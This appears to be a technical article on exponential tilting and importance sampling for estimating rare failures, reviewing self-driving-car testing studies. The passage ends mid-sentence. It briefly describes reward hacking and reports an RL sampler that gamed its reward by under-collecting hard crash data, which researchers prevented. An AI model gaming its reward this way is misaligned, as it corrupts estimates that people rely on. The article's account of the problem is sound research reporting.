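# Exponential tilting of generative models for rare-event testing, and how to measure tail coverage

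## What an exponential tilt does to a distribution

Exponential tilting changes a probability distribution so that outcomes with a chosen property become more common or rarer, while the distribution otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. Statisticians have long used it to study rare events by simulation. Researchers now also apply it to generative models, which learn from examples such as recorded traffic, past weather or written text and produce new examples of the same kind. A model that has learned from ordinary driving produces mostly ordinary driving, but a safety test of a self-driving car depends on crashes, which may appear once in a hundred thousand samples or once in a billion.

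The base distribution, written p, is the one the generative model has learned. The data distribution is the real one that produced the training examples, and p may approximate it badly in the tail, where examples were few. Tilting operates only on p, and what it can do to p follows from fairly simple mathematics, much of it from the 1930s. It is harder to determine whether p contains the rare events at all.

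### Why plain sampling is slow

Let F be the failure event, the set of outcomes that count as a failure of the system under test, and let P be its probability under p. The obvious way to estimate P is to draw n samples from the model, run the test on each, and divide the number of failures by n. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate has variance P(1 − P)/n. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by P, is √((1 − P)/(nP)), or roughly 1/√(nP) when P is small. Laub's lecture notes *Rare-event simulation* contain the derivation. A relative error of ε therefore takes about

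n ≈ 1/(P·ε²)

samples. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, and an error of 10%, that is ten million runs. The tester is in effect waiting for a hundred failures to occur, however long that takes.

*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that an estimate from far fewer than 1/P samples is very probably well below the true value. For example, if a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, someone who runs 20,000 tests will see no failures about 82% of the time.

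### The tilted distribution

A tilt needs a score S(x), a number for each outcome x that measures how far it has the property sought, such as how close two cars came to colliding. It also needs a tilt strength β. The tilted distribution is

p_β(x) = p(x)·exp(βS(x)) / Z(β),

where the normalising constant Z(β) is the average of exp(βS) under p. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0 nothing changes, a positive β favours high scores, and a negative β favours low ones. Papers on generative models usually call S the reward and β the inverse temperature; *WTF?!* (2026), on fine-tuning models that generate images, is one example.

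The tilt comes from insurance. Fredrik Esscher used it in a 1932 paper on the theory of risk, and Harald Cramér credited him in a footnote when using it in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018). Cramér wanted the probability that the sum of many independent claims is very far from its expected value, where the usual normal approximation fails. His answer became the founding result of large deviation theory, the study of how fast such probabilities shrink. Siegmund brought the tilt into computer simulation in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* (1976). *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* later credited him with the first logarithmically efficient algorithm for rare events in light-tailed problems, meaning that the number of samples it needs grows more slowly than any power of 1/P.

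The tilted distribution exists only if Z is finite, which is always the case when the score is bounded. If the score is unbounded, Z can be infinite. For example, if S is the outcome itself and p is an exponential distribution with mean 1, then Z = 1/(1 − β) for β below 1 and is infinite otherwise. Cramér assumed that the integral converges for all β in some interval around zero. *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (2020) states the equivalent condition that the tails decay exponentially. With heavier tails, such as those of a power law, Z is infinite for every positive β.

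What the tilt changes is easiest to read from a ratio of two outcomes, since Z then cancels:

p_β(x)/p_β(y) = [p(x)/p(y)]·exp(β(S(x) − S(y))).

At a given strength, an exponential tilt multiplies the odds between two outcomes by a factor that depends only on the difference between their scores, so two outcomes with equal scores keep their original odds. An outcome with p(x) = 0 keeps probability zero at any strength.

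Suppose a toy traffic model produces uneventful scenes 98.9% of the time, near misses 1%, rear-end collisions 0.09% and side collisions 0.01%. Their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the tilt uses β = 3. Collisions rise from one scene in a thousand to about one in four, and near misses rise from 1% to about 13%. Rear-end collisions are still nine times as common as side collisions, because both have the same score. If the model gives zero probability to a child running out from behind a parked van, no value of β will produce that scene.

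### Why this change and no other

Many other operations would also make collisions more common. One could simply discard the uneventful scenes. The case for the exponential form is that it disturbs the base distribution least, by a particular measure of disturbance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution r from p is

KL(r‖p) = the average, under r, of log(r(x)/p(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when r and p coincide and positive otherwise, because log t ≤ t − 1 makes the average of log(p/r) under r at most zero. It is infinite if r gives probability to something that p rules out.

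Now let m be the mean score under p_β, and let r be any distribution with that same mean score. By definition log(p_β/p) = βS − log Z(β). Writing r/p as (r/p_β)·(p_β/p) and averaging the logarithm under r gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖p_β) + βm − log Z(β).

The last two terms are the same for every r with mean score m. The first term is zero when r is p_β and positive otherwise. So among all distributions with mean score m, the tilted one is the closest to p.

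The same identity covers a second version of the problem, in which the mean score is not fixed in advance and r is chosen to maximise β times its mean score minus KL(r‖p). The maximum is log Z(β), and again only p_β attains it. Mandal, Gupta and colleagues state the result in this form, the most common in work on generative models, in *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026). Without the KL term, the best r would produce only the top-scoring outputs and discard the rest of what the model had learned, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) points out. A large β comes close to this. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the dangers as mode collapse, where the model produces only a few kinds of output, and reward hacking, where outputs score well without having the property the score was meant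 to capture.

For a tester, closeness to p is a kind of plausibility. The failures that a moderate tilt brings up are the most probable under the model among outputs with similar scores. This is useful only to the extent that the model's probabilities are accurate for such outputs.

### Reading the effect of β from log Z

Differentiating log Z gives Z′/Z, which is the average under p of S·exp(βS), divided by Z. That is the mean score under p_β. Differentiating again gives the mean of S² under p_β minus the square of the mean of S, which is the variance of the score. In short:

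(log Z)′ = mean of S under p_β, and (log Z)″ = variance of S under p_β.

Cramér gives both formulas. Unless the score is constant, its variance is positive, so the mean score always rises with β and each achievable mean score corresponds to exactly one β. This gives a rule for choosing β when failure means a score above some threshold. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) uses the β that puts the typical outcome on the boundary of the event.

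The first formula can also be used to find Z when no closed form exists. Integrating the mean score from strength 0 to strength β gives log Z(β), so the mean scores from a series of samplers at intermediate strengths are enough to estimate it.

### Getting the true probability back

The fraction of failures among tilted samples overestimates how often failures really occur, because the tilt makes them more frequent. Importance weights correct for this. A sample x drawn from a distribution q has importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate of P is the sum of the weights of the samples that fall in F, divided by the total number of samples n. This estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every part of F that p does, because summing q·(p/q) over F is then the same as summing p over F. For a tilted sample the weight is Z(β)·exp(−βS(x)), which is smaller for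 outcomes that the tilt favours more.

The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* gives the variance, from which the required sample size follows. For relative error ε it is

n = (A/P² − 1)/ε²,

where A is the average under q of the squared weight, with samples outside F counted as zero. If a few samples carry most of the total weight, A is large and the estimate is poor. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

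effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If k weights are 1 and the rest are 0, this equals k. The chapter cautions that the formula does not depend on what the samples are used for, and that an error estimate computed from badly unbalanced weights can be wrong, so a bad run may look like a good one.

### A worked example

Suppose X follows a standard normal distribution and failure means X > 4. The probability of failure is 0.0000317. Estimating it to 10% relative error by plain sampling takes 1/(0.0000317 × 0.01), or about 3.2 million, samples.

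Tilting the standard normal with S = x gives exp(−x²/2)·exp(βx) = exp(β²/2)·exp(−(x − β)²/2), so the tilted distribution is normal with mean β and variance 1, and Z(β) = exp(β²/2). The derivative of log Z is β, which matches the tilted mean. Setting β = 4 puts the mean on the boundary and gives the same sampler that the lecture notes *Importance sampling II* use for this problem. Half of the samples then exceed 4, and each sample x has weight exp(8 − 4x).

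To find A, one integrates the squared base density divided by the tilted density over x > 4. The exponent is −x² + (x − 4)²/2, which equals 16 − (x + 4)²/2, so A is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8:

A = 8.89 × 10⁶ × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹.

Dividing by P², which is 1.003 × 10⁻⁹, gives 5.51. Then n = (5.51 − 1)/0.01, or about 450 samples, roughly one seven-thousandth of the number plain sampling needs. About 225 of them land above 4. Their weights fall by a factor of 55 between x = 4 and x = 5, and their effective sample size is about 80.

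The same calculation works for other strengths:

| β | Centre of the tilted distribution | Share of samples above 4 | KL divergence from the base | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.00003% | 0.5 | 366 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0.003% | 0 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 2 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 450 |
| 6 | 6 | 97.7% | 18 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 8 | 99.997% | 32 | 1.1 million |

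At β = 8 almost every sample is a failure, but the estimate is hardly better than with no tilt, because the samples cluster around 8 while failures under the original distribution average 4.23, just above the threshold of 4. A high failure rate among generated cases therefore doesn't show that they are useful for estimation.

A negative β tilts the distribution toward benign samples. At β = −1 the event is 110 times rarer than under the base distribution, and at β = −4 its probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The same score can therefore produce reckless or careful traffic, depending on the sign of β, but the dangerous event is almost impossible to study from the careful samples.

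The tilt's advantage over plain sampling grows as the event gets rarer. For a normal distribution and a distant threshold a, plain sampling needs a number of samples that grows roughly like exp(a²/2), while the tilt with β = a needs about 1.25·a/ε². Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many normal inputs at once. When the failure boundary is smooth and has a single most likely failure point, the number of samples the tilt needs grows in proportion to the distance of that point in standard deviations. The number grows because only samples in a thin layer just past the boundary carry much weight. A sampler shaped to that layer needs fewer samples. The *Importance sampling* chapter treats the X > 4 problem with an exponential distribution that starts at 4, which by the same formula needs about 150 samples, or just one if the distribution is made four times as steep. But this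 requires knowing exactly where failure begins, which a tester of a complicated system seldom does. All of these figures also assume that the failures lie in one region. If there are several, a single tilt may miss some of them.

The example also has an exact formula for Z, a simplification that matters more for generative models. If Z is unknown, the usual approach is self-normalised weighting, which divides the weighted count of failures by the sum of all the weights instead of by n. That sum depends on samples from the ordinary part of the distribution, around zero, which a tilt of strength 4 almost never produces. The effective size of the whole tilted sample is only about one nine-millionth of its actual size, and estimating P to 10% with self-normalised weighting would take about 890 million samples, far more than with no tilt. So a method that steers a generator towards failures without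 also providing Z, or the probability of each sample, may be useless for estimating how likely failures are, even if it is excellent at producing them. Using the intermediate strengths described above is one way to avoid this problem.

### Three uses with different requirements

Testers use tilted models for three purposes. The least demanding is falsification, the search for at least one failure without estimating how often failures occur. It needs no weights and no Z, and β = 8 in the table works at least as well as β = 4. However, stronger tilts produce less plausible failures. A failure found at X = 8 exposes a real weakness, but the base distribution would reach it less than once in a quadrillion draws.

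Estimating a frequency requires a β near the boundary, weights, and Z or some substitute. Even a perfect calculation gives only the probability under the model p, which may differ from the real frequency. If the model makes crashes ten times too rare, the estimate will be ten times too low, and its small error bar won't reflect that.

Generating cases to train a system or fill a test suite requires samples that follow p_β and cover its full variety. Mandal and colleagues weight existing samples in proportion to exp(βS), with the weights summing to 1, and train a new generative model on the reweighted set. Their intended applications are finance and weather modelling. They also prove bounds on how far the result lies from the true tilted distribution, and parts of those bounds grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt. A system trained on tilted cases without correcting for the tilt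 will also learn to overestimate how often emergencies occur.

### The two kinds of generator

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to each example until only normally distributed noise remains. To generate an example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The direction of each step depends on the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which points toward more probable data. A neural network learns to approximate this gradient. (Many papers call it "the score", but it is unrelated to S.) Mandal and colleagues name three sources of error: the network's approximation, a noising process that stops before the data have become fully normal, and the finite size of the steps. Sampling from p_β exactly would require adding a second gradient to this one at each step, that of the logarithm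 of the expected value of exp(βS) for the finished output given the current noisy version. That expectation generally cannot be computed. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* describes a common shortcut, which is to estimate the finished output from the noisy one and evaluate S on that estimate. Steering the denoising steps with the gradient of a function such as S is called guidance.

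Autoregressive models produce a sequence one element at a time, each with a probability that depends on the elements before it. Language models write text this way, in tokens (words or pieces of words), and some traffic models choose each vehicle's next movement the same way. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so an importance weight between two such models can be computed exactly as a product of ratios, though over hundreds of steps that product can vary enormously. Exact tilting is difficult for the same reason as before, because it multiplies the probability of each possible next element by the expected value of exp(βS) over everything that might follow.

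In simple cases that expectation has a formula. The *Importance sampling* chapter considers a random walk that starts at 0, takes normal steps with mean −1 and variance 1, and stops when it leaves the interval from −5 to 10, and it estimates the probability that the walk leaves at the top. A million plain runs produced no such exit. A million weighted runs with the mean step raised to 0 gave an estimate of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ten million gave 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with an error margin of about 1.5%. Siegmund's rule, which is optimal in the limit of a distant upper boundary, reverses the drift to a mean step of +1. This is an exact tilt on the walk's final position, with β = 2 and Z = 1. Every walk that leaves at the top has a weight of at most e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the weights differ only by how far each walk overshoots 10.

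## Estimating how often a self-driving car crashes

In the random walk above, a single number controlled the tilt, and a formula gave its best value. No such formula exists for traffic, because a simulated scene depends on hundreds of numbers and the only way to find out whether a combination ends in a crash is to run it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a search algorithm to find a suitable sampler. Later methods are far more efficient, and can now estimate a crash rate from a few thousand simulated trips. But that estimate applies to a learned model of traffic, and its closeness to the rate on real roads is much less certain.

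### A model of ordinary traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles, including the car under test, on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. They learned a base distribution of ordinary driving for the other five from video of that road collected by the US Department of Transportation.

The researchers trained several artificial drivers by imitation learning. Each driver is a neural network that takes in a car's surroundings and chooses throttle and steering. A second network learns to tell this driving from recorded driving, and the first learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The researchers then fitted a normal distribution to the driver networks' parameters. Each simulation draws 404 of these parameters at random, so driving style varies from run to run. Starting positions, angles and speeds come from simple hump-shaped distributions that the researchers chose by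 hand. Speeds, for example, lie between 10 and 20 metres per second.

The spread of driving styles in this model reflects how much the trained networks differ from one another, which may not match how much real drivers differ. The model includes drunk or sleeping driving only to the extent that the recordings contain it or training happens to produce it.

Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. The study's safety measure f(x) is the lowest time to collision during run x, and a run counts as dangerous if f(x) is at or below a threshold γ. Lower values mean more danger, so f is a score with its sign reversed.

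This isn't quite the same as counting crashes, because the calculation measures from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, so f stays above zero even in a crash. A sideswipe gives a lower value than a front or rear collision because a car's centre is closer to its sides than to its ends. The paper's example videos include crashes with values from 0.23 to 0.56 seconds, and a run with a value of 0.23 seconds and no crash. The strictest threshold used, 0.14 seconds, picks out mainly sideswipes.

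### Fitting a sampler in rounds

The ideal sampler is the limit of a very strong tilt, the base distribution restricted to failures, but drawing from it requires already knowing where the failures are. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, looks for the closest available substitute within a convenient family. O'Kelly and colleagues used an exponential family, whose members have the form

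p_θ(x) = exp(θ·Γ(x) − A(θ)).

Here Γ(x) is a list of features of the scene, such as speeds and driver parameters, θ is a list of adjustable numbers, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the base distribution is the member of the family with θ = θ₀, then the ratio of any other member to it is exp((θ − θ₀)·Γ(x)) divided by a constant. Every member is therefore an exponential tilt of the base distribution, with a weighted sum of the scene's features as its score. The tilt changes the probabilities of possible causes of danger, such as the speed of the car behind, and the simulator then computes the time to collision. The constant has an exact formula for the distributions used in the paper, so the importance weights do too.

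Each round begins with a batch of runs from the current sampler. The method sets a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous runs meet, typically the worst 1%, and never makes it stricter than γ. Let d be the average of Γ over these runs, using their importance weights, and m the mean of Γ under the current sampler. In its idealised form, the update chooses the new θ so that

new mean of Γ = η·d + (1 − η)·m,

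where η is a step size between 0 and 1. This rule comes from minimising the KL divergence to the new sampler from a mixture of the dangerous runs and the old sampler. That amounts to maximising θ·(ηd + (1 − η)m) − A(θ), and the derivative of A is the mean of Γ, just as the derivative of log Z is the mean score.

The earlier problem, in which X is standard normal and failure means X > 4, shows how quickly this can work. The samplers are normal with variance 1, the method adjusts only their mean, and η = 1. The top 1% of samples from the base distribution lie above 2.33 and average 2.67, so the next round uses a sampler centred at 2.67. About 9% of its samples exceed 4. Its top 1% begins at 4.99, past the failure boundary, so the method uses 4 as the threshold. The weighted average of the samples above 4 is 4.23, so the sampler's mean settles there, close to the β = 4 that worked well before.

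### What the highway search gained

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and one that steered from camera images. For the lidar system, they ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations each, with η = 0.8, and then 100,000 more to make the estimate. The reference estimate of the probability that f ≤ 0.14, from 1.3 million plain runs, was 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. The fitted sampler gave 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, and 100,000 plain runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.

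The paper reports a gain of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling. That range compares the number of dangerous runs found, which is a poor guide to precision, as the earlier table showed. The reduction in variance is a better guide, and for the lidar system it was between 2 and 16 times, depending on the threshold.

Both figures leave out the 500,000 runs used to fit the sampler. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 in a million at the 0.14 threshold, half that of the fitted sampler. For the camera system, though, the fitted sampler was more precise even when the search runs are counted. The search took 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, followed by 50,000 runs for the estimate, and the standard error at a threshold of 0.22 was 18 in a million. Plain sampling with 50,000 runs had a standard error of 46 in a million, and another 20,000 runs would have lowered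 it only to about 39.

Engineers can also learn from the fitted sampler itself. It surrounded the tested car with other vehicles, raised the speed of trailing vehicles by 20%, and made lane changes and hard braking more common. Since every run has a known base density, engineers can rank the dangerous runs by how likely they are in ordinary traffic.

The large number of parameters limited how far the sampler could move. The mean of each network parameter could shift by at most 0.01, partly to keep the drivers realistic and partly because larger shifts made the importance weights numerically unstable. The family also has only one peak in each direction, so it fits poorly if failures occur in several separate regions. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to recognise the failure region, finds the region's locally most probable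 points, and samples from a mixture of normal distributions centred on them. When the base distribution is normal, this is a mixture of exponential tilts, one for each point. The method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a 10% relative error, and over 600 times fewer in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. These gains depend on the network having learned the failure region correctly.

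### A ladder of tilts

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tilted by the outcome of a run instead of its inputs. Their method moves a population of simulated scenes through a series of increasingly strong tilts,

ρ_k(x) = p(x)·exp(β_k·[γ − f(x)]_−),

where [y]_− equals y if y is negative and zero otherwise. The score is therefore zero for every failure, and for a safe run it is minus the margin by which the run was safe. Raising β makes safe runs rarer, the safest ones fastest, while failures keep their original odds relative to one another.

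The formula leaves out the normalising constant Z(β), which falls from 1 towards P, the probability of failure, as β grows. Because a failure has a score of zero, the share of failures under the tilted distribution is P/Z(β). If the ladder has K rungs, then

P = (Z₁/Z₀)·(Z₂/Z₁)· … ·(Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures on the last rung).

This turns a tiny probability into a product of moderate numbers, each of which ordinary sampling can estimate. It also avoids the earlier problem with self-normalised weighting, because each rung only has to overlap with its neighbours.

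The method computes each new β from the current samples. On rung k, the average of exp((β − β_k)·S) over the current scenes estimates Z(β)/Z(β_k) for any candidate β. The next rung is the largest β that keeps this ratio at or above a fixed threshold, which Sinha and colleagues set to 0.3. Each full step therefore multiplies the share of failures by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The last step is shorter if a full step would raise the share of failures above a chosen limit.

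For a failure with a probability of one in a million, log(10⁻⁶)/log(0.3) is 11.5. Eleven full steps raise the share of failures to 56%, and a shorter twelfth step completes the sequence.

Two operations move the scenes from one rung to the next. Resampling first draws a new population from the old one in proportion to exp((β_{k+1} − β_k)·S), so that the more dangerous scenes are copied several times and many safe ones are dropped. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then spreads the copies out. It treats a scene as a ball on a surface that is lower where the tilted density is higher, and each move gives the ball a random push and lets it roll for a while. The gradient of the log density of the base distribution pulls the ball towards plausible scenes, and the gradient of f pulls it towards dangerous ones, more strongly as β increases. A final accept-or-reject step keeps the samples consistent with the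 tilted distribution.

With scenes from both rungs available, bridge sampling gives a better estimate of each ratio. Writing r(x) for exp((β_k − β_{k−1})·S(x)), it uses

Z_k/Z_{k−1} = (average of √r on rung k−1) / (average of 1/√r on rung k).

The "neural" part of the method is a network that learns a reversible map from each tilted distribution to an approximately standard normal one. After this mapping, Hamiltonian moves work better and neighbouring distributions overlap more.

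The experiment ran 1,000 scenes in parallel. Each rung took ten simulator runs per scene, eight for the moves and two for the neural map, so a ladder of 12 rungs takes 1,000 + 12 × 10,000 = 121,000 runs. The same number of runs with plain sampling would produce no failures about 89% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues proved that, for a ladder of K rungs and a large number of scenes N, the squared relative error is on average at most about 2KD/N. D is at least 1 and is larger when neighbouring rungs overlap less. If D were 2, a ladder of 12 rungs with 1,000 scenes would have a relative error of at most about 22%. Plain sampling would need about 21 million runs to match that. The proof assumes that the moves explore each tilted distribution fully, so the guarantee no longer applies if they cannot carry scenes between separate failure regions.

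### Rockets and racing cars

Sinha and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling and with multilevel splitting, an older method that uses a series of hard thresholds on f instead of smooth tilts. They also tried the ladder without the neural map. All methods had the same number of simulator runs, between 71,000 and 111,000. The relative errors in the table are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report over ten trials.

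| Test | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Ladder without map | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy problem | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
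| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which a small car must climb out of a valley. Other researchers had formally proved that one controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a very small random starting speed, and the controller failed 16 times in a million. The failure region has a thin, irregular shape, which explains why the methods without the neural map did worse than plain sampling.

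The rocket tests varied 100 numbers that describe gusts of wind during a landing. The last two rows compare two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car on tracks whose shape is set by 24 numbers. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the network that averaged 899 had disastrous runs less than half as often. Even the full method had errors of 35% and 48% on these two rows. It had to use gradients estimated by a separate statistical model because the simulator provided none.

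The ladder does best when failures are very rare. On the toy problem, plain sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about one in a thousand, because the other methods have a fixed overhead. None of the six tests involved human drivers, and the authors specified the base distribution in each one. The paper is strong evidence that a ladder can estimate a small probability under a known distribution, but it includes no test on a distribution learned from traffic.

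### Changing one driver at a time

Importance sampling is also harder on real trips, because every vehicle makes a new choice many times a second and the importance weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices. Suppose a sampler changes each choice so slightly that the average squared ratio is 1.01. After ten altered choices, the effective sample size is about 90% of the number of trips. After 1,000, the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and the effective sample size is about one 21,000th of the number of trips.

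Feng, Sun and colleagues took advantage of this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by altering very few choices. Their base distribution comes from two large driving datasets gathered at the University of Michigan. At each moment, a formula estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to crash into the tested car within about a second. If there is no appreciable danger, all vehicles follow the base distribution and the ratio is exactly 1. Otherwise, the method alters only the most threatening vehicle's behaviour. A neural network selects the probability ε that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and its other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their usual proportions.

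For example, suppose a driver has a 0.0001 probability of cutting in and the sampler raises this to 0.01. The trip's weight then falls by a factor of 100 if the driver cuts in and rises by about 1% otherwise.

The network learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by a reward. A trip without a crash earns zero. A crash earns a penalty that grows with its importance weight, so maximising the reward minimises the variance of the estimate. The "dense" version of this training discards all moments at which no manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash. Feng and colleagues proved that this leaves the average training signal unchanged while reducing its noise. In a related task, causing as many crashes as possible, ordinary training made no progress because crashes are so rare. Dense training removed 99.3% of the time steps and succeeded.

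The researchers also found that if the network collects its own training data, it can raise its reward by collecting less data on crashes that are hard to estimate, which makes the estimated crash rate too low. They prevented this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that used ε = 0.01.

In the basic test, a car drove 400 m on a simulated two-lane highway. Under the base distribution it crashed 1.58 times per ten million trips, and plain sampling needed 190 million trips to estimate that rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. The trained sampler needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. It made crashes 20,000 times more common, but its efficiency rose only about a tenth as much because its crashes have unequal weights. It needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that plain sampling reaches with about 30.

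The gain was similar at a simulated roundabout and fell to about 940 times for 25 km highway trips. With a different driving system and no retraining, it was still about 1,000 times. On two physical tracks, where a real car reacted to simulated traffic, Feng and colleagues report a gain of about 100,000 times. For those tests they replaced the data-based drivers with simplified ones, because even the accelerated test would otherwise have taken around 10,000 laps. The figure of roughly 2,000 is therefore a better estimate of the gain with realistic traffic. Neither figure accounts for training.

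### Crash rates in 2025 and 2026

The Michigan group has developed this approach into a proposal for independent safety tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a manoeuvre's criticality as its probability under the base distribution times the estimated probability that it leads to a crash. They sample the most threatening vehicle's manoeuvres from a blend of the base distribution and the normalised criticalities. The normalised criticalities are an exponential tilt of the base distribution, with β = 1 and the logarithm of the estimated crash probability as the score. With exact crash probabilities, this tilt would reproduce the ideal sampler step by step. The crash probabilities are estimated by assuming that the tested car behaves like a human driver, and blending in the base distribution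 limits the error when that assumption is wrong. Importance weights then correct the final crash rate as before.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, had estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for the same system, about 2,000 times the human rate. Its ratio is higher partly because its estimate for Autoware was higher, but more because it used a lower human rate, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

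A car that crashes every 330 miles isn't a demanding test for a rare-event method. Plain simulation could measure that rate to 10% in about 33,000 miles. Measuring the rate for a car as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million miles, and a regulator would most need the acceleration for cars that safe.

Other recent work generates failures without estimating their frequency. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, describes a diffusion model trained to produce potential failures of a car at a simulated four-way intersection.

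### Crashes in the model and crashes on the road

All these estimates converge on P, the probability of failure under the base distribution. The frequency on real roads is

P × (average of the data density divided by p, over the model's own failures) + (probability of real failures that p rules out).

More simulation makes P more precise but doesn't help estimate the other two quantities. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as plain sampling from their simulated traffic. They also make a stronger claim, that results in this traffic can represent real-world safety because the traffic model comes entirely from driving data. This requires the model to be accurate in exactly the situations where it had the least data.

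Sinha and colleagues assume that the base distribution is known, and warn that if it differs from reality, people could become overconfident in the system under test. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated. They argue that the search still finds dangerous scenes efficiently even if the distribution is somewhat wrong.

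The reply is sound for falsification. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues found that the car could freeze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. They reported the bug, and the developers fixed it. Finding it was useful regardless of how often the model produced that situation. But accepting the reply means no longer claiming to know a crash rate, which was the main reason for keeping importance weights.

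A more modest use of the estimates is to compare two systems under the same model, in the hope that its errors affect both equally. This is reasonable if the systems fail in the same kinds of scene, but one of the two racing networks had two distinct types of failure and the other had one. If the model makes one type of failure too rare, the comparison favours whichever system is prone to it.

Liu and colleagues try to correct the base distribution. Because a model of normal driving may produce crashes at the wrong rate, they add human error explicitly. At each step, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then adjust the frequencies of different errors, by a factor of between 0.5 and 2 in each round, until the simulated mix of crash types is close to that in real records. The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per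 million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data.

This is the most direct answer to the objection so far, because it uses evidence from actual crashes. But the close agreement is weaker support than it looks, since the model was tuned towards crash records. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, and a model can get their total right and still misjudge how people behave around an automated car that brakes early or hesitates at a junction. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the highway recordings they used contain no information on this either. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so their estimate excludes every crash that begins with a failure to detect an object. They list the realism of simulated drivers and of simulated sensor data as open problems.

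Sinha and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to calculate the highest failure probability over all distributions within some distance of p. If the distance is KL divergence, the worst-case distribution is an exponential tilt of p, with a score of 1 for failures and 0 for everything else. For a failure probability of one in a million, a divergence of 0.000014 allows a tenfold increase. To rule out an error of that size from ordinary driving data alone, a tester would need at least tens of thousands of independent recorded scenes and a model whose other errors were all smaller.

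## Traffic agents tilted towards bad or good driving

The Michigan method leaves most driving decisions unchanged and makes one vehicle hostile at moments of danger. A tilt can instead act on every decision a simulated driver makes, using a prediction of how well the rest of the drive will go. In *CtRL-Sim*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024) built drivers that become more reckless or more careful as the user changes one number. But the reckless and careful settings led to almost the same number of crashes until the researchers added thousands of staged attacks to the training data.

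### Drawing a return, then an action

Rowe and colleagues took the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of nine-second recordings of real traffic, and replayed it in a physics simulator. They gave every vehicle three rewards at each tenth of a second. The collision reward is −10 while the vehicle touches another one, plus a bonus that rises from 0 to 1 as the distance to the nearest vehicle grows from 0 to 15 metres. The road-edge reward works the same way, but its bonus stops growing at 5 metres. The goal reward is 1 if the vehicle gets within a metre of the real vehicle's final position. A vehicle's return G is the sum of one kind of reward from the present moment to the end of the drive.

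A neural network then learned two distributions for each vehicle at each moment. One gives the probability of each possible return in the current situation s, and the other gives the probability of each action (acceleration and steering) in that situation for a given return. Drawing a return from the first and then an action from the second imitates the recorded drivers. To change the driving, CtRL-Sim draws the return from

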